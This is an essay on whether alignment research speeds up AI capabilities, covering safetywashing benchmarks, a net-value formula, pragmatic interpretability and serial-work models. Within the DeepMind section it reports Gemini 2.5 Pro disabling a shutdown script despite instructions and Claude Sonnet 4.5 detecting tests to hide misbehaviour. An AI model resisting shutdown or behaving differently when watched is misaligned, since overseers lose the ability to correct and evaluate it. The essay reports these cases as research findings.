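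In a later review of *Defining alignment research*, another forum user suggested similar criteria. Research should explain underlying mechanisms, give methods that work when even one failure is unacceptable, be mathematically precise, and cover the humans whose wishes the AI is supposed to follow as well as the AI. The reviewer agreed that research with these qualities helps capabilities too, but argued that research without them is clearly the worse choice, because it is often enough to make AI more capable and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

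This is a good reason to prefer interpretability to RLHF when other things are equal, but they often aren't, and it doesn't show that any particular interpretability project is worth doing. The commenter who wanted to sort research by goals thought that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations might even do harm, and Ngo agreed that a project's place on the spectrum should also depend on its feasibility. Researchers can produce theory that nobody is able to use in time. Ngo also concedes that the placement of each field is subjective, which makes it easier for people to describe their own work as more principled and more concerned with the worst case than it is.

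### Whether companies would pay for it anyway

TW123, a user of the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), thought that arguments about whether a company's work is "real" alignment often hide a different question, roughly whether somebody is a good person for doing it. TW123 suggested asking two questions instead. Does the research have a chance of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, after allowing for any harm done by bringing AI closer? And do the market, governments, public opinion and status in Silicon Valley already reward it enough? Research is worth praising and recommending to others if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

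In 2017 there was a strong case that RLHF was neglected, since most of the researchers Christiano talked to thought it was impractical. After ChatGPT, companies selling chatbots needed no encouragement to use it. RLHF stopped being neglected within about five years because the research succeeded. Companies already have some reason to pay for interpretability, because engineers who can see why a model fails can fix it faster. They have less reason to pay for research into whether a model that sells well has goals its developers never intended.

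In the EA Forum thread *Alignment and capabilities*, someone wondered whether alignment as a whole is neglected, since AI companies want aligned systems, which are more useful. A commenter granted in reply that if "capabilities" means anything that makes AI more useful to a customer, then alignment research is by definition part of capabilities research, but said it is a very small part. The commenter listed cheaper and faster chips, and the software used to program them, as capabilities progress that is not alignment progress.

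A researcher makes more difference in a neglected area, but the difference can be good or bad. If companies would have developed a method next year, a safety researcher who develops it now does little good or harm. If they would have ignored it for ten years, the same researcher may do a lot of both. RLHF looked neglected in 2017, so the safety researchers who took it up may have sped up AI more than they would have by joining a crowded field. In TW123's test, only the question about risk can separate good neglected work from bad, and answering it requires the same estimate of acceleration that people hoped to avoid by sorting research.

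### Critch's case against a single scale

Critch argues that people confuse two scales. One ranges from technical safety research to capabilities research. The other ranges from research that makes humanity safer to research that shortens timelines, the time left before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. People assume that technical safety research must make humanity safer, and Critch gives several reasons to reject this.

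The reason most relevant to RLHF is that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten timelines. When researchers find a way to make an AI system do what people want, companies use it almost at once to ship products and build better tools for their own developers. Critch makes a similar point about interpretability, since developers who understand what they are building can build faster. He also argues that technical safety advances sometimes make humanity less safe, depending on who uses them. For example, an AI that obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building something dangerous.

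Critch adds that shorter timelines are not always bad. If AI arrives after computing power has piled up unused, progress could be abrupt, so an earlier arrival might be safer. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was happening, though he said that he might be wrong about this and that his argument did not depend on it.

If Critch is right, RLHF and interpretability both shorten timelines and neither is safe in itself, but two projects can shorten timelines by very different amounts. RLHF contributed to a product that changed the whole industry's plans, while the evidence that interpretability has shortened timelines is much thinner. In one forum argument, a participant who thought interpretability had almost no side effects on capabilities challenged the others to name one substantial advance in the state of the art that it had decisively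 influenced. The best answer was Hyena, a model design whose developers cited interpretability work on induction heads, and the person who offered it was unsure whether Hyena would live up to its paper. H3 is a similar case and is untested in the largest models. So someone can agree with Critch that both kinds of research shorten timelines and still think that one project is a much better bet.

Instead of replacing the scale, Critch tells researchers to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. That would have been a useful question for the RLHF team in 2017, because their employer was the company most likely to use the method. But a researcher who wants to go ahead can imagine responsible users as easily as they can think of a favorable label for the work. Still, they would have to name the users, and a colleague could check whether the description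 was realistic.

### Measuring safety scores against capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) objected in *Safetywashing* to settling the question by argument, because people can make equally plausible cases for and against calling almost any topic "safety". They proposed measuring instead, and examined whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks used to compare models) are simply the more capable models.

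They needed a single number for how capable each model is. They took 12 capability benchmarks, covering such things as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and collected scores for 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have not yet had training as assistants. The calculation for each group then ran as follows:

1. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the average model got 0 and the spread was the same everywhere. Otherwise a benchmark with widely scattered scores would have dominated.
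2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Benchmarks on which the same models tend to do well get large weights.
3. They gave each model a capabilities score, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, got 4.85, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny one, got −7.56.
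4. They ranked the models by this score, ranked them again by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. The result is 100% if the order is identical, −100% if it is reversed, and near zero if the rankings have nothing to do with each other.

The single score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so treating capability as one quantity was reasonable for that group. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

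| What a good score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about long passages | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday ethical considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that judges prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
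| Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Doesn't repeat the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capabilities. Correlations with training compute were similar. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks, and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they think it also happens without any intention to mislead. People tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, and researchers have reason to describe their projects in terms that grantmakers like.

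A small change in the measure can change whether research is judged to advance alignment or capabilities. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is 50% confident in every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is always certain and always right. But the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a score of 0, which is better. In Ren and colleagues' data for language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

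RLHF roughly trains a model to give answers that people or automated judges prefer, so the relevant benchmarks are those that measure this preference. These benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. MT-Bench is in the table, and Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two anonymous models, had a correlation of 62.1%. These high correlations fit Ngo's decision to put RLHF beside scaling. Ren and colleagues left out the study of a model's internals because it had no well-established benchmarks.

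### What a correlation across models can show

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities does not show that a safety project made AI more capable. More capable models have learned more facts, so they repeat fewer common misconceptions and score higher on TruthfulQA. But training a weak model to avoid those misconceptions might raise its TruthfulQA score without changing its mathematical ability.

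The correlation may also come from something that affects both scores. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of its study, pointed out that newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety work. The reader added that if companies began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the weapons benchmarks would start to correlate positively with capability, and that anyone could lower a correlation by choosing models with a lot of safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations were not causal and depended on the choice of models and benchmarks, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

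*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how much a common cause can contribute to a correlation. It tested 10 models in 10 languages and compared accuracy on a general knowledge test with a score for cultural sensitivity. The correlation was 0.84 (84% in Ren and colleagues' notation), but it fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average. Most of the correlation came from some models, or some languages, doing better on both.

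A low correlation is equally weak evidence of whether work is useful. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar fault in R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

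Ren and colleagues' choice of safety benchmarks is also open to question. They classed GPQA under scalable oversight because its developers hoped that researchers would use its hard questions in experiments on how people can get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. Such experiments would measure how well the people do, but Ren and colleagues measured how many questions the models got right by themselves, which is bound to track capability. They reply that existing evaluations do not separate oversight from general ability. That is a fair criticism of the evaluations, but it is a weaker claim than their conclusion that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research.

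Other researchers have since used some of the same benchmarks to measure capability instead. Wang and colleagues used GPQA this way. *PropensityBench* (2025) used LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's rating there and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. This relabeling supports Ren and colleagues' complaint that people have been giving two names to one thing. It also means that the two studies cannot simply confirm or contradict each other.

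The studies from 2025 and 2026 use different models and tests, so they do not update the finding of "around half", but they show how much the answer varies. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate a computer, the more capable models were generally safer, although the researchers left out runs in which the agent failed at the task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) partly avoids the problem of common causes by comparing successive models from one company. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, the capability score on its human rights scenarios rose by 0.71 and the score for avoiding harm fell by 0.09.

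Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some of this variation is chance. Among the first seven models they tested, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks on another test, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which makes such accidents less likely, but many of the later comparisons involve ten or fifteen.

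"Safety" may not be a single property that rises or falls with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and concluded that they measured three separate abilities. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar pattern across 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models in much the same order, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. The paper adds that this does not prove bad design, since many safety concepts may have several parts.

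Correlations across models are most useful for a question close to TW123's, which is whether companies will improve a safety score without help. If the score rises whenever companies build more capable models, they probably will, and safety researchers can work on problems that greater capability doesn't fix or makes worse. Ren and colleagues recommend this, but acknowledge that the correlations can change. TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models than it later became, and Ren and colleagues thought sycophancy might become more correlated too.

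To find out whether a particular project advances capabilities, researchers need a different kind of measurement. They can measure one model's general ability and safety before and after applying the new method. The participant who defended interpretability in the argument about Hyena recommended this, and complained that without it researchers were getting away with asking others to trust their intuitions. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they rejected alignment methods that damaged a model's general abilities, though they were checking for losses, not gains.

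A before-and-after test of RLHF would show how much more useful it made a model. It would not count the money that other companies spent on AI after they saw ChatGPT succeed. The same test would have found no capability gain from the work on induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues described existing models and introduced no new method. Any gain came later, through H3.

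## Estimating relevant understanding per unit of time

A before-and-after test measures what a new method does to one model. It cannot measure the understanding a project would add, or the understanding the whole field would lose if the project brought dangerous AI closer. Someone choosing a project has to subtract that loss from the gain. The commenter in Baker's thread, who told people to look for the most relevant understanding per unit of time, addressed only the gain.

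### The calculation

Suppose alignment researchers together produce R units of relevant understanding a year, and dangerous AI is T years away. By the time it arrives they will have R × T units. Now some of them take on a project that yields U units and brings the danger closer by d years. The total becomes U + R × (T − d), so the project has changed it by U − d × R. The project also takes up t years of researchers' time, which they could have spent on something else. The figure to compare across projects is therefore

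net rate = (U − d × R) / t

A positive result doesn't justify a project by itself. The project also has to be better than the best alternative the same people could have worked on.

U is the product of three guesses: how much people would learn from the project, the chance that the findings bear on the alignment problem people will actually face, and the chance that somebody uses them in time. A study that would yield 20 units of understanding, with a 50% chance of bearing on the real problem and a 60% chance of being used in time, has a U of 6. If one of the three guesses is off by half, so is U.

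Understanding has no natural unit, but we can measure it by the relevant output of an average alignment researcher in a year. R is then the number of researchers. In a field of 1,000 people, a project that brings dangerous AI one day closer takes away a day of work from each of them, a total of 1,000 person-days, or about 2.7 years of one person's work.

Both U and d should count only what would not have happened otherwise. People are tempted to apply this to one side only. In an argument under *What just happened?* about whether speeding AI up could make it safer, a commenter called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to take credit for the good effects of one's work while treating the bad ones as inevitable. (How to estimate d, and whether a day lost near the end is worth more than an average one, are hard enough to need separate treatment.)

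The choice of unit can also tempt researchers to discount lost time. A researcher who thinks most colleagues are wasting their time will rate their own project at many times the average, and a lost day will seem unimportant in comparison. The arithmetic is correct, since a field that learns nothing loses nothing by stopping a day early. But a low opinion of other people's work, combined with a high opinion of one's own, can justify almost any amount of acceleration. Similarly, if Baker is right that most interpretability research mainly helps capabilities, that research does more harm than its defenders think, but a day of the field's time is also worth less than they think.

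The commenter's rule, U / t, ranks projects in the same order as the full formula when d × R is too small to matter, or when every option sets the field back by the same amount for each month of a researcher's time. This covers many ordinary decisions, such as whether to study deceptive answers in one published model or another. The full formula is needed for a choice between a project that might change how companies train their models and one that almost certainly won't.

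### Two imaginary projects

This example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. The field has 1,000 researchers, so R is 1,000 units a year, and losing one day means losing about 2.7 units. Project A takes two person-years, yields 6 units and brings dangerous AI one day closer. Project B also takes two person-years but yields 3 units and does not bring dangerous AI any closer. The last three rows show the results for project A if its researchers have misjudged it.

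| | Understanding (U) | Days closer (d) | Cost to the field | Net | Net per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, as estimated | 6 | 1 | 2.7 | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Project B | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| A, if it yields half as much | 3 | 1 | 2.7 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| A, if it costs twice as many days | 6 | 2 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| A, if both are true | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | −2.5 | −1.2 |

A produces twice as much understanding per unit of time as B, but the two are nearly equal after subtracting the harm to the field. Either error by A's researchers would put A well behind B, and if they have made both, they would have done more for alignment by taking two years off.

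The calculation is still useful because it shows what the decision depends on. A beats B only if it brings dangerous AI less than about 1.1 days closer. Nobody can estimate d to a tenth of a day, so an honest researcher should conclude that A has no real advantage. The result would be clearer if A yielded 60 units, because A would then beat B even if it brought dangerous AI 20 days closer.

Errors of a factor of two would do less damage if they were equally likely in either direction. Suppose A's true yield is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 units, and the true time it takes is equally likely to be half a day, one day or two days. A then averages 3.8 units, still ahead of B's 3, and wins in five of the nine combinations. Consistently overestimating yield and underestimating time ruins the estimate, and motives tend to push people who want to do A in that direction.

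In this example, a project of average productivity, which yields 2 units in two person-years, would do net harm if it brought dangerous AI closer by more than about 18 hours. If Christiano's guess of "a few days" for his work from 2017 to 2020 means three, this imaginary field would lose about eight units, so he would have needed to be roughly twice as productive as the average researcher over those four years to make up for it. Many people would say he was, but that is a judgement about U.

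### Curiosity and practical use

Ngo and Marks disagreed about that judgement in the comments on *What just happened?*. Ngo thought researchers get too little information from asking only whether an approach works. He would rather they noticed something puzzling and tried to explain it. He liked the work on grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples suddenly starts getting new ones right. He also liked the work on double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. He accepted that double descent is much more relevant to capabilities, but he welcomed the research because people were investigating something that confused them.

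Ngo does not try to estimate d, and is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He thinks research is robustly valuable if people of high integrity do it with the aim of deep scientific understanding.

Marks replied that Ngo overrated people's ability to recognise real progress by argument, and that Ngo's way of choosing promising work would leave him open to intellectual fads. Marks pointed out that Ngo often praises interpretability, while many interpretability researchers consider their own field full of shoddy work and illusory progress. Ngo answered that he mostly meant Olah's early work on circuits and what followed from it, including induction heads, rather than the typical interpretability paper.

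Marks had made the positive case in an August 2024 talk, which he later wrote up as *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. He worries about two kinds of bad finding. The first kind is illusory. Saliency maps, for instance, are meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on to classify it, and they can look convincing, with a bird's eye and beak picked out. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the maps looked just as convincing. The technique seemed to do little more than find edges.

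Other findings are true but unimportant. Marks imagines someone discovering that a rounding problem makes GPT-2's internal signal for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times larger than it should be, a finding nobody could use.

Marks's remedy is to use the finding to solve a problem outside interpretability, and to do so better than the best alternative that works under the same constraints. Making a model more honest would count if the new method beat telling the model to be honest or training it on honest examples. Finding the circuit for some behaviour would not count, because that task requires interpretability by definition. The problem can be a toy one. He recommends that more interpretability researchers take this approach, but not all of them.

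One of Marks's own results shows how demanding this is. He and his colleagues wanted to train a program to identify people's professions from short biographies, using data in which profession and gender always went together. They found the units inside a language model that seemed to respond to gender, switched them off, and beat the only other method they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training worked about as well. Until someone finds a task on which deletion fails and his method succeeds, he will worry that the method is just "fancy token deletion".

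A reader objected that information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication, has proved useful far outside its original field, and that its elegance would have been the best predictor of this. The reply, evidently from Marks, was that a first practical application is better evidence than elegance, since many elegant mathematical structures have no use. He agreed that after enough applications, one more would be weaker evidence than elegance. The reader's argument also relies on hindsight, because people remember the elegant theories that became useful.

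Marks is more convincing than Ngo about whether a finding is real, but his test helps much less in judging whether it is relevant to alignment, because any use will pass. H3 passes easily, and it is also the best evidence that the work on induction heads helped capabilities, so a demonstration of this kind can raise the estimates of both U and d. The choice of problem therefore matters as much as success in solving it. Marks narrowed that choice in a follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, where he argued that researchers should leave problems they can readily detect in a model's behaviour to standard machine learning. Companies have the most reason to fix visible faults, so his advice should steer people away from some of the most commercially useful work.

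### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had reorganised its research around tests like these. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made. It now typically starts a project from a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe powerful AI, and then picks a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about how close they are to the North Star. According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the equivalent of 30 to 60 people were working full-time on this kind of interpretability.

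The team's ideal example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's group found a pattern in the model's internal signals associated with being tested, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The group understood very little of the model's internals, but they had repaired a safety test that no longer worked.

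The case for proxy tasks rests mostly on the experience of Nanda's team with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal signals as combinations of a few features that people can hopefully recognise. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how faithfully they reproduced the original signals. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant. The team learned much more when it tried the autoencoders on actual tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from them would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. They were good for discovering unexpected things, such as that models keep track of which people and places they have information about. The team decided that the technique did not justify the field's level of investment, and doubts it could have reached that conclusion with any confidence without the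 tasks.

Ngo's taste is consistent with the team's tests here, since he doesn't praise the sparse autoencoder work either. But he was writing in 2026, after the disappointing results were public, so this isn't evidence that someone relying on taste alone would have noticed the problem earlier.

Google DeepMind also tells researchers to try the simplest method first, because quick methods give better "insight per unit time". For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they had an answer without examining its internals.

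Nanda's team still allows curiosity-driven work, but with a time limit. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is promising. Researchers who reach their limit without finding a proxy task should normally drop the idea, though they may extend the limit once. The team acknowledges that Lindsey's group at Anthropic works differently and does unusually well. In one project, that group started with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and worked for a month or two without a definite goal before finding a direction in the model's internal signals that seemed to correspond to its assistant persona. Nanda's team grants that this work might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on proxy tasks from the start. It attributes the group's success to early access to new models and very good research taste, and expects that these reasons will not apply to many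 readers. The team thus concedes much of Ngo's case as it applies to the best researchers, but researchers must still judge whether they are among them.

Part of the disagreement is about time. Nanda's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and cares especially about the next two to five. Ngo says he now understands why the wider field often takes decades to recognise a breakthrough, and he advises people to panic less about short timelines. A discovery that needs twenty years to be recognised has a high U if dangerous AI is forty years away and almost none if it is five years away. Two people who agree about the science could therefore rank the same projects in opposite orders because they expect dangerous AI at different times.

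Proxy tasks can also go wrong. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss any model that was deceiving people strategically. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that research cannot serve both understanding and a metric, because the metric "eats the other", and that researchers should commit to one. That is too strong as a general rule. In one of the team's own proxy tasks, people try to work out a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, which is hard to do well without understanding something. But the critic is right that researchers are under pressure to favor the metric, since a number is easier to report than an insight.

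Outside the AI companies, Barez, Haklay and colleagues similarly argue in a position paper that people should judge interpretability by how far its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions beyond interpretability. Like Marks's test, this standard identifies work that people can use, but not what they will use it for.

For example, in a project that Nanda's team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They suspected that the original model could already do things like backtracking, and mainly lacked a sense of when to do them. To check, they let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to tell it when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is a good test of the hypothesis, but it also gets better reasoning out of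 a weaker model. The direct gain is small, because the method requires a reasoning model. But anyone designing a cheaper way to train reasoning models would want to know the result, so it belongs in the estimate of d as well as U.

### How well experts can rank safety research

Ngo and Marks differ on how far a knowledgeable person can recognise good research by thinking about it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured something close to this in *TASTE*. To build a test of whether AI models can judge safety research, they first had to find out how often human experts agree.

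Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, most of which it had derived from real proposals by professional researchers. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 (what a typical language model would produce) to 5 (what a full-time safety researcher would produce) and stated their confidence. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took two proposals that one researcher had ranked and checked whether the researchers in the other pair had ranked them the same way, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

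| Judgements | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

Overall, the experts agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion by itself didn't help. Agreement rose clearly above chance only for judgements that people still felt strongly confident about after discussion, which were less than a fifth of the total. The 83% agreement rate comes from too few comparisons to mean much by itself, but in a larger set of proposals that answered different questions, agreement similarly rose from 64% to 79% when the scores were at least two points apart.

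For the finished benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had ranked with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts agree with these rankings 77% of the time, or 83% when counting only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. People are likely to quote these figures, but they describe the easiest cases. For an ordinary choice between two reasonable proposals, 53% is the better guide.

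Researchers who agree 53% of the time may still be doing better than guessing. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% corresponds to each being right about 62% of the time. Averaging the opinions of many such people would give a fairly reliable ranking, but only if their errors are independent. Researchers who trained in the same programmes and read the same forums probably share some mistakes, which would make them agree more often without being more accurate. Nobody carried out the proposals, so there is no way to check who was right.

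Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement:

| Reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
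| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More time and better writing would fix many of the misreadings and gaps in knowledge. The two largest causes are harder to remove, and they are the same disagreements that divide Ngo, Marks and Nanda's team. Researchers who expect different things of future AI will disagree about whether a finding is relevant to the real problem, and those who weigh tractability differently will disagree about whether anyone can use it in time.

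The study may understate what experts can do. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The researchers also judged some proposals outside their own specialities. The proposals may have been closer in quality than the projects a researcher really chooses between, because one AI model wrote them all. However, the researchers had no stake in the proposals, which should make them easier to judge honestly than their own. They were also scoring research quality, so the study provides no evidence about how well anyone can estimate d.

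AI models might one day make more neutral judges, but so far they are worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the benchmark's rankings 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. Some errors came from giving too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, although the models were instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

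If experts can barely rank proposals after reading them, a short trial may be a better guide than a long argument. In the two person-years that project A would take, one researcher could try about fifty ideas for two weeks each, drop the ones that fail, and learn much more about the rest than a panel could have predicted. This is the best argument for the pragmatic programme, and it doesn't require settling first whether curiosity or practical use is the better guide.

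But a trial improves only the estimate of U. Most of the harm in d comes from what other people later do with the result, which a trial can't show.

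## What it costs if powerful AI arrives sooner

Researchers can learn from a short trial how much a project will teach them, but not how much a lost day is worth. The previous section's calculation valued every lost day at the field's average daily output. Many people who accept the rest of the calculation reject that value. Some think it is far too low because part of the work can't be hurried. Others think it is too high because a day lost now is partly regained later, or because someone else would have used it up anyway.

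### Work that cannot be hurried

Nate Soares of MIRI kept hearing researchers say that their work advanced capabilities but advanced alignment more, and so did good on balance. He responded in a 2022 forum post with a deliberately simple model in which aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thought a more realistic picture was 1,800 people taking ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join.

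If powerful AI is 26 years away, four people who start on the long pieces now will finish with a year to spare. If a project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but brings powerful AI two years closer, those four people will each be a year short when the AI arrives. People will have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years of work and still be unable to align it. Yet the project looks worthwhile if every person-year counts equally, because it supplies 900 person-years, while a field of 184 people loses 368 in two years.

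Trading two units of alignment for one of capabilities fails in the same way. Suppose each project saves the field two months of parallel work and brings powerful AI one month closer. The first twelve projects do no harm in this model, because there is a year to spare. After the thirteenth, the field has saved 26 months of parallel work but no longer has time to finish the serial work. It didn't need those savings, since it already had 26 years to do five years of parallel work.

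Because nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, each lost month lowers the chance of having enough time. If powerful AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 16 and 36 years from now, the chance of having the necessary 25 years is 55%. Moving that whole range two years earlier cuts the chance to 45%, a loss of about 0.4 percentage points per month.

Soares thought that studying how existing models behave is mostly parallel work, which many people can do at once, and that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial, with each step depending on the last. He imagined a conscientious capabilities researcher objecting that even if few calendar years remain once dangerous AI is close, there will be many researcher-years, because the problem will attract the best minds and a lot of money. Soares replied that general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of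 algebraic geometry needed somebody to go away and think for years. Technical fields often advance when a new generation, trained on a half-right framework, finds a better one. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years won't be enough, even with plenty of funding.

In a later post he added that leading alignment researchers don't "stack". Each tends to follow their own intuition, so a newcomer starts a new path and does little to shorten anyone else's. In the simplest version of his argument, every path takes 30 years and extra people don't help at all. Real paths differ in length, so extra people help a little. If each path is equally likely to take anything from 20 to 40 years, the expected time is 30 years for one researcher, 24 for the quickest of four, and 22 for the quickest of nine.

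The model favours the kind of theory MIRI has specialised in, which is a good reason to examine its premises closely. One commenter pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, which are almost uniquely serial, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal with more resources, as in wartime. Someone replied that the choice of examples was no coincidence, because alignment is not yet an engineering problem. In their view, nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle, and large numbers of engineers can help only after somebody has worked that out.

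Another commenter thought a rough craft of alignment might be enough if people could keep it ahead of capabilities. Marks's plan to use each generation of AI to help align the next depends on the same assumption. If that assumption is right, AI systems would do many of the serial steps, perhaps much faster than people could, and the 25 years might shrink to a manageable length.

The most useful question in the thread was whether building powerful AI also has serial and parallel parts. If it does, a safety project that only helps with the parallel part may not bring powerful AI any closer, because the builders are still waiting for the serial part. The commenter who asked suspected that Soares saw few serial steps left in building powerful AI. But researchers can still ask whether anyone is held up for lack of their result, which is more definite than asking whether it helps capabilities.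 Companies probably aren't waiting for another efficiency trick if they have fifty others in the queue, but they might be waiting for a method they need to turn a language model into a product.

Forecasts have also changed a lot since 2022. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of forecasts from November 2026, gives a substantial chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2027. On that timeline, if four pieces of work really need 25 more years each, it is already too late to finish them, and a safety project that shortens the remaining time by three days changes nothing. Somebody who believes in 25 serial years should therefore care much less about the days lost to other people's projects than about halting AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes roughly this position on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting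 group. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate a deal.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A lost week matters most to people who, like Amodei, think the remaining work will take about as long as the time left to do it. It matters less to anyone who thinks there is far too little time or far more than enough.

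### The overhang argument

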